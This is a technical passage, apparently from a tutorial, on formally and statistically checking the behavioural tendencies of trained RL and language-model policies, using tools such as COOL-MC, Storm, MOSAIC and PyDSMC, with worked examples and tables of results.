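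The same applies to labels unrelated to distance. For the trained policy in Gross's bridge model, the probability rises from 0.036 for the label "failed" to 0.119 for "critical" and 0.362 for "poor", while the lowest achievable value stays at 0. The choice of label therefore changes the size of the tendency by a factor of ten but not its direction.

### Preferring one side, one object or one action

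If "left" and "right" label the squares on either side of an obstacle, this query gives the probability that the robot passes on the left first:

`P=? [ !"right" U "left" ]`

Swapping the labels gives the probability for the right. The two probabilities may add up to less than 1, since some runs may pass on neither side. A difference between them can come from the layout, for example if the goal is on the left. To check this, one can mirror the layout and run both queries again. If the policy itself has no bias toward either side, the two probabilities swap.

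"Until" can also express which object the robot reaches first. With three targets, `P=? [ !("target1" | "target3") U "target2" ]` is the probability that the robot reaches the second target before the others. For the robot in the previous section that favoured the second target on its list, this probability would be higher than the proportion of cases in which that target is the closest. One can test for this tendency by changing the order of the list without moving the targets.

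Actions need an extra step, because labels describe states. PRISM's suggested solution is to add a small module whose variable changes when the action occurs, and then to query that variable. COOL-MC instead labels each state with the action that the policy chooses there. Gross used these labels for the platelet policy, which can order from 0 to 30 units on a weekday:

- `P=? [ F<=200 "pr30" ]` is the probability that it places the largest possible order within 200 steps.
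- `P=? [ F ("pr0" & "monday") ]` is the probability that it ever orders nothing on a Monday.
- `T=? [ F "pr19" ]` is the expected number of steps until it first orders 19 units.

The second query needs to name the day because ordering nothing is the only option at weekends, so counting all days would treat a rule of the model as a preference of the policy. The third query returned about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which is more than 500,000 years at the model's two steps per day. Seven order sizes had an infinite expected time, and Gross reports that the policy never chooses them. An infinite expected time alone would show only that the policy might never choose them, for the same reason as in the counts above. The query `P=? [ F "pr…" ]`, with the order size filled in, can confirm that the policy never chooses that size, because it returns 0 for an action that never occurs.

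An action that occurs eventually may still be rare, so a preference is better measured by a count or a long-run share. The share of states is a poor substitute because it counts a state that almost no run visits as much as one that every run visits. In the bridge study, the policy chose minor repairs on two bridges and major repairs on the third in 33.6% of the states in its induced chain, but the share of years in which it did so may differ. Measuring agreement between policies by the share of states has the same weakness. In Gross's work on writing network weights directly, one repair raised a network's agreement with the optimal actions to 98.4% of the states in a dataset, but the repaired network broke a fuel-reserve requirement.

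### Excessive caution

A robot can also keep too far from obstacles, or wait too long before passing them. One measure is the expected number of moves compared with its minimum. In the two-route example this is 6 for the clear route and 3.94 for the short one, although crashes account for a little of the difference. For waiting, we can label the states in which the robot stands still before the end of a run as "wait", with a reward structure of the same name:

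- `R{"wait"}=? [ C<=100 ]` is the expected number of steps spent waiting in the first 100.
- `P=? [ F G "wait" ]` is the probability that the robot stops at some point and never moves again.
- `P=? [ G !"end" ]` is the probability that the run never finishes, which also covers a robot that drives in circles.

A robot that waits forever has a perfect crash record, so these queries are a useful complement to any limit on crashes or closeness.

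Turning back is another form of caution. Gross and Spieker used an until formula over the positions of their Freeway chicken to check whether it returns to its starting position once it is on the road. Under the policy, the probability was 1. The maximum probability over the full MDP was also 1, but showing that the chicken could have kept going would require the minimum, `Pmin`.

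## How is a trained policy turned into a model that can be checked exactly?

All the queries so far run on a policy's induced Markov chain. For a robot with two routes, we can write this chain by hand. But a neural network gives an action for only one state at a time, so a program has to build the chain state by state. COOL-MC, which Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez introduced in 2022, does this by connecting a trained policy to Storm.

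### Building the chain one state at a time

COOL-MC takes an MDP written in PRISM's language, a trained policy and a query. It starts at the MDP's initial state and looks up the policy's action there. It then adds the states this action can lead to, along with their probabilities, and ignores the other actions. It repeats this for each new state until none are left, then passes the finished Markov chain to Storm. The pseudocode below is adapted from the algorithm in Gross's bridge study.

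```
chain = empty
to_visit = [initial state]
while to_visit is not empty:
    take a state s out of to_visit
    if s is already in the chain: skip it
    add s to the chain, with its labels
    if the query is already decided in s: skip the rest
    a = policy(s)
    if a is not available in s: a = first available action
    for each s' with P(s, a, s') > 0:
        add the transition s -> s' with probability P(s, a, s')
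        add s' to to_visit
give the chain and the query to Storm
```

The two-route example from the previous section has 13 states: the start, four squares beside the obstacle, six squares on the clear route, the goal and the crash state. If the policy picks the short route, the program stops after building 7 of them. It leaves out the six squares on the clear route because none of the policy's actions lead there.

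The size of the chain depends on the query, because exploration stops wherever the query is already decided. In the bridge study, the chain had 27,856 states for the probability that a bridge ever fails, but only 5,174 for the probability that one ever falls into poor condition. The second chain stops once a bridge is in poor condition, so it can't be used for the first query. Someone looking for many tendencies may therefore have to build many chains. Building and checking these two took 51 and 6.5 seconds.

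The way COOL-MC handles unavailable actions can also affect the results. A network may choose an action that the current state doesn't allow, such as repairs that cost more than the remaining budget. COOL-MC then takes the first available action in alphabetical order. In the bridge model this is "do nothing on all three bridges", so a policy that chose repairs over budget would look like one that neglects repairs. The result applies to the real system only if it handles such choices in the same way.

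### Policies that choose at random

For a stochastic policy, the program has to follow every action that the policy might take. The last few lines of the loop become:

```
    for each action a with policy(a | s) > 0:
        for each s' with P(s, a, s') > 0:
            add policy(a | s) * P(s, a, s') to the probability of s -> s'
```

This is the weighted average from the first section. Gross and Spieker tested it on three tasks with policies trained by the algorithm PPO. One was the simplified Freeway game from the first section. In Crazy Climber, also a simplified Atari game, the player climbs a wall and must avoid falling objects. In Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. Gross and Spieker compared their method with two others. One treats the policy as deterministic by always taking its most likely action, as COOL-MC originally did with stochastic policies. The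 other leaves out the policy and checks the full MDP. Times are in seconds.

| Query | Most likely action only | Stochastic policy | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Freeway: returns to its starting position | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 0.07 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
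| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

The shortcut gives the right answer for three of the four queries but the opposite of the right answer for Crazy Climber, probably because that query has no time limit. A policy with a 0.1% chance of a fatal move at every step has a 63% chance of making one within 1,000 steps, and is certain to make one eventually. The shortcut removes these rare moves by keeping only the most likely action. Which chain to check depends on how the policy will be used. If the deployed program always takes the most likely action, the shortcut's answer of 0.0 for Crazy Climber is correct for that program.

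Keeping only the most likely actions can also change the policy's behaviour without changing the collision probability. In Avoidance, the stochastic policy visits every cell, and its model has 15,625 states, or 25³, the number of ways to place an agent and two obstacles on 25 cells. With only the most likely actions, the model has 625 states, or 25², which suggests that the agent never leaves its starting cell. The collision probability is 0.84 in both models.

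In Gross and Spieker's results, the full MDP and the chain built from the stochastic policy have the same number of states and differ only in the number of transitions (1,529,185 against 892,165 in Avoidance). This contradicts their statement that the full MDP has more states than the chains built by the other two methods. One would expect equal state counts if the network gives every action a nonzero probability, as networks trained with PPO usually do, because building the chain state by state then excludes no states. Building the chain was also much slower than checking the full MDP, because the program had to query the network in every state.

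### What the cost depends on

COOL-MC never looks inside the network. It passes in a state and reads off an action, so the method works in the same way for 2 layers or 200. Some other methods translate the network's weights into constraints, and Gross and Spieker point out that these don't scale well to networks with many layers and neurons. (The next section covers some of them.)

A larger network makes each call slower but adds no states to the chain, and the slower calls may add little to the total time. For the stochastic policies in the table, Avoidance took about 85 milliseconds per state with 64 neurons per layer, while Crazy Climber took about 32 milliseconds with 1,024. The Avoidance chain has 57 transitions per state, compared with 7 for Crazy Climber, so most of the time probably went into adding transitions.

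Building the chain usually takes much longer than checking it. For a simplified version of the Atari game James Bond, Gross and the other developers of COOL-MC needed 1,997 seconds to build a chain with 159,744 states and 0.28 seconds to check it.

How much smaller the chain is than the full MDP differs greatly between studies. All the policies in the next table are deterministic.

| Model | Full MDP: states | Full MDP: transitions | Chain: states | Chain: transitions |
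|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 112,821 | 717 | 35,045 |
| Taxi with two jobs | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 50,915,203 | 27,856 | 227,468 |
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 | 5,209 | 41,987 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 |

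The reduction is large when the policy's choices determine most of what happens. A policy that orders platelets sensibly never reaches most of the possible combinations of stock, so its chain has only 0.3% of the states. In the sepsis model, by contrast, each state of the chain leads to 49 others on average, and every patient condition remains reachable under the trained policy.

Collision avoidance shows why the method still fails on large environments. On the 10 × 10 grid, the chain has exactly 100³ states, one for each way of placing the agent and two obstacles. The policy controls only the agent, and the obstacles move at random, so no policy can keep the obstacles out of most positions. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP for this grid but could check the chain. For the 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC spent almost two hours building the chain, and then the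 check failed. By the same formula, a 20 × 20 grid would give 64 million states. Adding a third obstacle to the 10 × 10 grid would multiply its states by 100, to 100 million, so more memory helps only a little.

### What the construction assumes

COOL-MC's answer is exact for the chain that it builds. Whether it is also right for the real system depends on several assumptions.

Exact checking requires a known, finite model, and wrong probabilities in that model can make the result wrong. In the room from the first section, if the robot beside the wall actually gets stuck with probability 0.10, not 0.04, and reaches the goal with probability 0.70, the true success probability of the "side" policy is 0.875. A checker using the old probabilities still returns 0.95. COOL-MC lets a user train a policy in one simulator and check it on a separately written PRISM model, without assuming any formal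 relation between the two. If they differ, the result describes the policy's behaviour in the PRISM model.

Small simplifications can affect how often rare events occur in a model. In the platelet model, Gross cut off daily demand at 20 units, so larger spikes never occur. This makes the sudden stockouts described in the previous section slightly too rare.

A model also has to be finite, or the loop never ends. Adding a counter for total steps to the room would make the model infinite, because every return to the open would count as a new state. Volk and colleagues warn about such counters in their tutorial, and the Python library they use to build models stops at a size limit the user can set. A robot's exact position in metres causes the same problem, since there are infinitely many positions.

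The **Markov property** fails when the model leaves out something that persists from one step to the next. Suppose a floor is wet on half of all days, and the robot slips on 20% of its moves when the floor is wet and never when it is dry. A model that leaves out wetness would use the average, a 10% chance of slipping on each move. It would put the chance of ten moves without a slip at 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The real chance is the average of 1 (on dry days) and 0.8¹⁰ (on wet days), which is 0.55. Adding "wet" or "dry" to the state solves the problem, but the model may then have up to twice as many states.

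COOL-MC needs a policy without memory because it queries the policy only once per state. Suppose a robot in the room takes "side" the first time it is in the open and "middle" on every later visit. COOL-MC would get "side" from its one query and use it for all visits. Storm would then calculate a probability of 1 that the robot is beside the wall at some point, although the true probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.111 = 0.82. Policies that use recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, have the same problem.

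Again, one can add the missing information to the state, here a true-or-false variable for "has been in the open before". *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* suggests this for treatments that depend on a patient's history. The sepsis model already includes a little history, because one of its 47 features is the fluid dose over the previous four hours. Adding variables works well if the policy's memory holds one fact, but a long memory can make the model too big to build.

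The chain has a fixed initial state and covers only what can happen from there. A delivery robot checked from the charging station might behave quite differently if it started in the kitchen. To cover several starting points, a modeller can add an artificial first state that leads to each of them with a given probability. The sepsis model does this with the mix of patients in its hospital data. In the bridge model, the first step gives each bridge one of the three best condition ratings at random, which makes 27 possible starts.

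The answer is then an average over the starts, which can hide a high risk at one of them. The bridge policy's failure probability of 0.0355 could mean that all 27 starts carry a small risk, or that one start has a failure probability of 0.96 and the other 26 have a probability of zero. Computing the probability for each start separately would distinguish the two cases.

The check also doesn't cover what happens after the modelled task ends. In a November 2026 study, Gross had language models write the weights of small networks for the taxi task. All six networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When the task was extended to three jobs, four of them still succeeded with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed this difference, because its chain stops when the second job is done.

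### Games with several agents

The same construction can be extended to agents that take turns. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, adds a state variable that records whose turn it is. A small wrapper program reads this variable and passes the state to that agent's network. The rest of COOL-MC treats the wrapper and networks as a single policy, so the result is an ordinary Markov chain.

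The largest saving came from a betting game in which each agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one riskier than the other. The full MDP fit in memory for at most 23 agents, when it had about 100 million states. With trained policies, COOL-MC could handle over 100 agents. The chain for 100 agents had only 100 states, because these agents' choices left almost no randomness in the game, and building and checking it took 296 seconds. The first agent never chose the riskier machine in these games. The time per state grew quickly with the number of agents, which Gross considers the limit of the method here.

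For a full simplified Pokémon battle, in which both sides start with 100 health points, the full MDP did not fit in memory and COOL-MC did not finish within 24 hours. Gross therefore checked only the end of the game. With 20 health points and one healing potion left, the first agent used the potion with probability 0.65. The chain for this agent had 6,720 states, while the full MDP had over 31 million and did not fit in memory. With 5 health points each and no potions, the first agent won with probability 0.34 and the second with 0.66. These probabilities describe how the agents play from those positions, but not how often they reach them.

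In a third game, three agents collected coins on a 4 × 4 grid, and the probability that two of them ever collided was 0.36.

Gross also reports that in tic-tac-toe the second agent always marks the middle row in the order left, right, centre. The query was a chain of nested "until" operators, and its result was 1.0. But under the usual meaning of "until", this formula is true for any order of the three marks. The result therefore shows only that the agent takes the whole row, and a different formula would be needed to establish the order.

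The extension doesn't support queries about rewards, because the joint policy doesn't record which agent receives which reward. It also takes each network's most likely action, so the problem with Crazy Climber could occur here too.

### Language models as policies

A language model can also serve as a policy if something translates states into text and text into actions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a prompt template for each task that explains the rules and ends with the current state. The model replies with the name of an action, which a parser extracts. If the parser finds no valid action, it uses a default. COOL-MC checks the policy formed by the prompt, model and parser together, so a better prompt might change the results.

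They tested five small open models on three tasks:

- In Frozen Lake, here a 4 × 4 grid with four holes, the robot moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side.
- In the taxi task, the car has to reach a petrol station before its fuel runs out.
- In the stock market task, a trader tries to increase a small amount of capital without going bankrupt.

The table gives the probability of failure for each model. The last row is for policies trained by reinforcement learning with the algorithm DQN.

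| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into the water | Stock market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with DQN | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral stays out of the water on Frozen Lake because it never gets far from the start, like the robot in the previous section that waits forever. Its chain has only 4 states, too few to include the goal, which is at least six moves away. Its score of 0 looks like the best result in the table, but a second query for the probability of reaching the goal would also have returned 0.

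In the taxi task, every state in the language models' chains has exactly one successor. Each chain is therefore a single run, and simulating the taxi once would have given the same answer. Model checking is more useful for the other two tasks, which involve chance.

Run times are much longer when calls to the policy are slow. DeepSeek-R1 is the smallest of the five models, but it writes out its reasoning before it answers. It took 15,276 seconds (over four hours) to build and check a chain with 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. Gemma 3n took 3 seconds for a chain of the same size.

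Language models normally choose their words at random. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. Their results are exact for that seed, but another seed could give a different policy with different tendencies. Checking the random version would require the probability of each reply, which the software they used to run the models did not provide.

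Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) work with those probabilities directly in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. They build a Markov chain in which each step adds a token (a word or part of one) to the text. To keep the chain finite, they follow only the most likely tokens at each step. Even so, following three tokens at each of ten steps can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different texts.

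We can infer little about current models from the 2025 results. In the November 2026 study, Gross used two much newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on versions of the same three tasks. The models wrote out the weights of a network that chose the actions, which is arguably harder than choosing the actions directly. In all 18 runs, the first network the pipeline accepted had the highest success probability that any policy can achieve, which is 0.822 for Frozen Lake.

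These tasks are also much smaller than those language models now do. The largest model in the November study has 16,496 states, while current language models often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The state of such a project includes the contents of every file, and the language model's next action depends on the whole conversation so far. This violates the assumptions that the model being checked is small and finite and that the policy has no memory. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey published in August, reports that none of the studies it included applies this kind of PCTL checking to the plans of language-model agents. It suggests estimating a Markov chain from recordings of the agent's runs instead, which gives up the exact model that COOL-MC relies on.

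## What can be checked when the environment has no exact finite model?

COOL-MC can't build a Markov chain for an environment with infinitely many states, unknown probabilities or too many states to store. One can still check a policy in such an environment by grouping states and computing bounds, by estimating a Markov chain from recorded runs, or by sampling runs and counting how many satisfy the property.

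### Grouping states and computing bounds

MOSAIC, an algorithm that Bacci and Parker introduced in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), checks deterministic policies in continuous environments. It assumes a known formula for how each action changes the state, and chance enters only through faults in carrying out the actions. In the experiments, the system carried out each action twice by mistake with probability 0.2. MOSAIC bounds the probability of reaching a failure state within a fixed number of steps:

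1. It covers the possible starting states with boxes. For a pendulum, a box is a range of angles combined with a range of angular velocities.
2. It splits each box into pieces in which the network always chooses the same action. To test a piece, it adds an output to the network that is negative exactly when the network picks a given action, and computes an upper and a lower bound on this output. If both bounds are negative, the network always picks that action in the piece. If both are positive, it never does. Otherwise, MOSAIC halves the piece and tries again.
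3. It applies the action to the whole piece with interval arithmetic, which gives a box containing every possible next state. A fault leads to a second box with its own probability.
4. It repeats this until it reaches the step limit or a box overlaps the failure states.
5. It passes the result to PRISM as an MDP whose states are the boxes, and PRISM computes the maximum probability of failure.

Because the policy is fixed, the choices in this MDP represent uncertainty about which piece of a box the system is in, rather than the policy's actions. Taking the maximum assumes the worst piece every time, so the result is an upper bound for every starting state in the box. If the bound is too high, MOSAIC splits the starting box and rebuilds that part of the model.

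Bacci and Parker tested this on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a moving cart, for up to 7 steps. The pendulum's MDP started with up to 160,000 states and grew to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and the analysis took about 50 minutes. For some starting states the bound was 0, which proves that the model cannot fail from those states within 7 steps. However, 7 steps is short compared with the runs of up to 1,000 steps used to train the controllers.

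*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach to stochastic policies. Two states in the same group may then have different action probabilities, so each transition gets an interval, such as 0.2 to 0.35, instead of a single number, and the resulting model is called an interval MDP. An optimisation program finds the highest and lowest value of each network output over the group, which bound the action probabilities. If the bounds for any action are further apart than a chosen limit, the method splits the group. PRISM then uses the worst choices and the worst probabilities within the intervals.

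The next table gives some of the bounds. In the ball task, the agent hits a ball with a paddle and fails if the ball stops bouncing. In the cruise control task, a car follows another and fails if it catches up. "Merging" means reusing an earlier group whenever a new one lies inside it, which saves time.

| Task | Steps | Shape of groups | Spread limit | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
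|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

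All the bounds for a task are correct, so the cruise control policy fails with probability at most 0.031. Someone who stopped after the 29-minute check would know only that the probability is at most 0.62.

### Why the bounds can be too wide to show a tendency

A group can contain combinations of values that never occur. Suppose a robot is between 0.6 and 1 metre from a wall and slows down as it approaches, so that at distance d its speed toward the wall is d − 0.6 metres per step. After one step it is always 0.6 metres away. The smallest box around these states combines any distance from 0.6 to 1 with any speed from 0 to 0.4. This includes a robot that is 0.6 metres away and moving at 0.4 metres per step, so interval arithmetic puts the next distance anywhere from 0.2 to 1. If "near" means within 0.3 metres, the upper bound on the probability of being near is 1, although the true probability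 is 0.

Using one box for the closer half of the states and another for the further half narrows the next distance to between 0.4 and 0.8, which is enough to get a bound of 0. Octagons are more precise still, because they also limit the sums and differences of two variables and so capture that distance minus speed is 0.6. In the ball task, the rectangles grew so large that they overlapped the failure states.

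Wide probability intervals have a similar effect, which grows with the number of steps. Suppose a policy steers toward a wall with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 at each step, depending on the state. This spread of 0.3 is within the table's limit of 0.33. Over 7 steps, the probability of steering toward the wall at least once is then between 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52 and 1 − 0.6⁷ = 0.97. If the baseline is 0.7, we can't tell whether the policy has a tendency.

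Both of Bacci and Parker's methods return only the upper end of such a range. An upper bound below the baseline can rule out a tendency, but showing that one exists requires a lower bound above the baseline. In principle, we could get a lower bound from the same MDP by computing the minimum probability instead of the maximum, and counting a box as near only if all of it is near. In 2020, Bacci and Parker left lower bounds to future work.

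### Estimating a Markov chain from recorded runs

If the probabilities are unknown, we can estimate them from recordings. Suppose we record 100 complete runs of the robot that always takes "side" in the room from the first section, and count how often it went from each state to each next state.

| From | Visits | to open | to wall | to goal | to stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 154 | 30 | 124 | 0 | 0 |
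| wall | 124 | 24 | 0 | 94 | 6 |

Dividing each count by the number of visits gives the estimated transition probabilities. For example, the estimated probability that the robot moves from the open to the wall is 124/154 = 0.81 (true value 0.8), and the estimated probability that it gets stuck beside the wall is 6/124 = 0.048 (true value 0.04). A model checker can then check the resulting Markov chain like any other.

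For this chain, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.94, the same as the share of the 100 runs that reached it. These two numbers are always equal if the runs are complete and start in the same state, so for this query the chain gives no more information than counting the runs. The chain is more useful for questions we can't answer directly from the recordings, such as how often the robot would succeed if it got stuck half as often.

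The estimates are poor for states that the robot rarely visits. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die thrown five times without showing a particular number. At 90% confidence, a standard method can only place the probability of that number between 0 and 0.55. Similarly, if a robot has passed through a narrow doorway five times without touching the frame, the counts give a probability of 0 for touching it. Every query on the estimated chain is then computed as if touching the frame there were impossible.

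It is safer to give each transition an interval and check the resulting interval model, which returns a range for the answer. For 95% confidence that all the intervals are right at once, each one needs a much higher confidence. With 100 transitions and the standard method, an interval of ±0.05 takes 1,659 visits to the state where the transition starts. If only one run in a thousand passes through that state, we need about 1.7 million runs. Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude, partly with tighter intervals and partly by skipping transitions whose probabilities can't affect the answer.

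More data doesn't correct errors caused by badly chosen states. Suppose a robot always drives beside a wall for exactly 10 steps and then leaves, and its position is recorded only as "near" or "far". One in ten of the steps that start near the wall ends away from it, so in the chain the robot leaves with probability 0.1 at each step. The chain gives the correct average time near the wall, 10 steps, but it also gives a probability of 0.27 that the robot leaves within 3 steps, which never happens. A million runs would give the same wrong probability with a very narrow interval around it.

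A finer set of states, such as one that records how long the robot has been near the wall, would fix this, but each state would have fewer visits. One can test a choice of states by comparing the chain's predicted probability of satisfying a specification to the fraction of held-out runs that satisfy it.

### Sampling runs and counting

Statistical model checking doesn't need a list of states at all. The checker simulates the policy many times, checks the specification on each run, and reports the share of runs that satisfy it. Let p be the true probability, p̂ the share in n independent runs, and ε the error we are willing to accept. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the share is too high by ε or more:

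P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The same limit holds for a share that is too low, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). We want this to be no more than δ, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with a billion states needs no more runs than the four-state room.

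*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) instead recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. For the same error and confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, with the maximum needed when the probability is one half. The interval is much narrower when the probability is near 0 or 1. For example, if none of 18,445 runs crashes, the upper limit on the crash probability is 0.0002 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.01 with Hoeffding.

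Budde and colleagues also found that many tools give wrong results more often than their stated error rates allow. Of the ten tools that let the user set a target error for a probability, only two defaulted to a method with a proven guarantee, and PRISM was not one of them. A common mistake is to compute a confidence interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. This favours samples in which most runs happen to have the same outcome.

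Counts, such as the number of steps near an obstacle, are harder to estimate than probabilities. Suppose a robot gets trapped beside an obstacle for 1,000 steps in one run out of 1,000 and otherwise stays clear. The average is 1 step per run, but 500 runs have a 61% chance of including no such case, which gives an estimate of 0 with no apparent error. In an experiment with a similar model, Budde and colleagues found that the textbook 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. Limiting the length of each run solves the problem because it also limits the count. With at most 100 steps per run, Hoeffding's inequality again gives 18,445 runs, but for an error of one step.

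### The Racetrack study

*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to a driving task called Racetrack. (Gros is not the Gross who developed COOL-MC.) A car on a grid has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step it can change its speed by one unit in each direction, but the change fails with probability 0.2 because the road is slippery. The network receives the car's position and speed, its distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and the way to the goal. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal and between −20 and −50 for a crash. With larger penalties for crashing, the car learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones it learned to crash quickly.

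They tested the networks on three maps, starting the car at rest in each cell and estimating the probabilities of a crash and of reaching the goal, with an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The results form a heat map of each track:

- On the smallest map, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1 but relatively high in the left turn before the goal. On the two larger maps it was above 0.5 over significant areas, and it generally rose with the distance from the goal.
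- On the larger of the two simple tracks, training for 90,000 episodes instead of 70,000 raised the average return slightly. But in one area near the start, the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25.
- On the ring-shaped map, the car can take a route through the top or the bottom. A network trained only from the starting line had ignored the top route completely, because it had first found the goal through the bottom one. Training from random cells fixed this.

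The ignored route is a tendency in the sense used here. The project's website, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, lists a preference for one route over an equivalent one as something the method can reveal. The results about walls are less direct, because the study measured how often the car hits a wall, not how close it drives to one. A car might follow walls closely and safely, or keep to the middle and crash in the turns. The same simulator could distinguish these cases by counting the steps the car spends in cells next to a wall. Gros and colleagues also hand-wrote a simple policy that brakes near walls and otherwise accelerates toward the goal. It took more risks than the trained networks and reached the goal less often than the best of them.

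Each cell's estimate has a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01, so about 25 estimates could be outside that margin on a map with 500 road cells. A single odd cell is therefore weak evidence of a tendency, but estimation error can't explain a large area with a crash probability above 0.5.

When Gros and colleagues enlarged one map until its MDP had almost 150 million states, the number of runs needed per cell barely changed. COOL-MC, by comparison, failed on a laptop at 3 million states. Testing every cell still takes a lot of computation, and their scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing time.

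### PyDSMC

The Racetrack study used a formal model of the game, but most training environments exist only as programs. PyDSMC, a tool that Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues presented in August 2025, works with any environment that follows Gymnasium, the most common programming interface for reinforcement learning. The user writes a function that maps a recorded run to a number, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The tool then chooses a statistical method and simulates runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough.

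Gros and colleagues' eight examples include an agent that crosses a grid with three moving obstacles. It reached the goal in 49% of runs, had an estimated collision probability of 0, and took 112 steps on average. They conclude that it often stands still until time runs out. This explanation fits the numbers, because if the runs without success all lasted the full 144 steps, the successful ones took about 79 on average. But an agent that walked in circles would produce the same numbers. Counting the steps without movement would show which explanation is right.

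The collision result also shows why the choice of confidence interval method matters. By PyDSMC's criterion, 1,000 runs were enough for this query. If none of the runs contains a collision, the tool's default method gives an interval of zero width, while the Clopper–Pearson interval extends up to 0.0037. PyDSMC offers methods with proven guarantees as an option.

The PyDSMC paper also compares agents' scores during training with their scores in separate test runs. The training scores mostly fell outside the confidence interval for the agent's real performance, because an agent explores at random during training and its policy keeps changing. Recordings from training are therefore a poor guide to a finished policy's tendencies.

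### Checking the network alone

Many verification tools leave out the environment and analyse only the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification. The user specifies a set of inputs and a set of bad actions, and the tool either finds an input in that set that leads to a bad action or proves that there is none. For example, it might prove that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never drives forward, even if its sensor readings are slightly off.

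A step-wise result doesn't show how often the robot is in such a situation or what happens afterwards. Some newer tools compute the whole region of inputs that lead to a bad action. Like the share of states, the size of this region is a poor measure of how often the robot takes that action, because the robot may never enter the region.

Marzari and colleagues classify methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one step or several, and how strong their guarantee is. A tendency is a property of whole runs, so it needs a multi-step method, and only three of the methods in their main table are multi-step. "Probabilistic" can mean two things. MOSAIC gives a bound on a probability, and the bound is certain to hold in the model. Statistical model checking also estimates a probability, but there is a 5% chance that the range it gives is wrong.

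| Method | What it needs | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Markov chain | a known finite model | the probability in the model, up to numerical tolerance |
| Abstraction with bounds | a formula for the environment, and the network's weights | a value that the probability in the model can't exceed |
| Chain estimated from runs, with intervals | enough visits to each state that matters, and well-chosen states | a range that contains the probability with a stated confidence |
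| Chain estimated from runs, counts only | the same | an estimate with no stated error |
| Statistical model checking | a simulator, or the real system | a range that contains the probability with a stated confidence |
| Step-wise verification | the network's weights | whether a bad action is possible for a given set of inputs |

### Does a result about a model apply to the real robot?

Nearly every row of this table is open to the objection that the model or simulator differs from the real world, so a result about it may not apply to the real robot.

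One check is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the uncertain numbers and repeating the query. In the room, a higher chance of getting stuck beside the wall lowers the "side" policy's success probability, as in the previous section, but the probability that this robot is ever beside the wall stays at 1. If the "middle" robot drifts to the wall on 20% of its moves from the open instead of 10%, its probability of ever being there rises only to 0.222. The difference between the two policies remains large, so the tendency is a safer conclusion than either robot's success rate.

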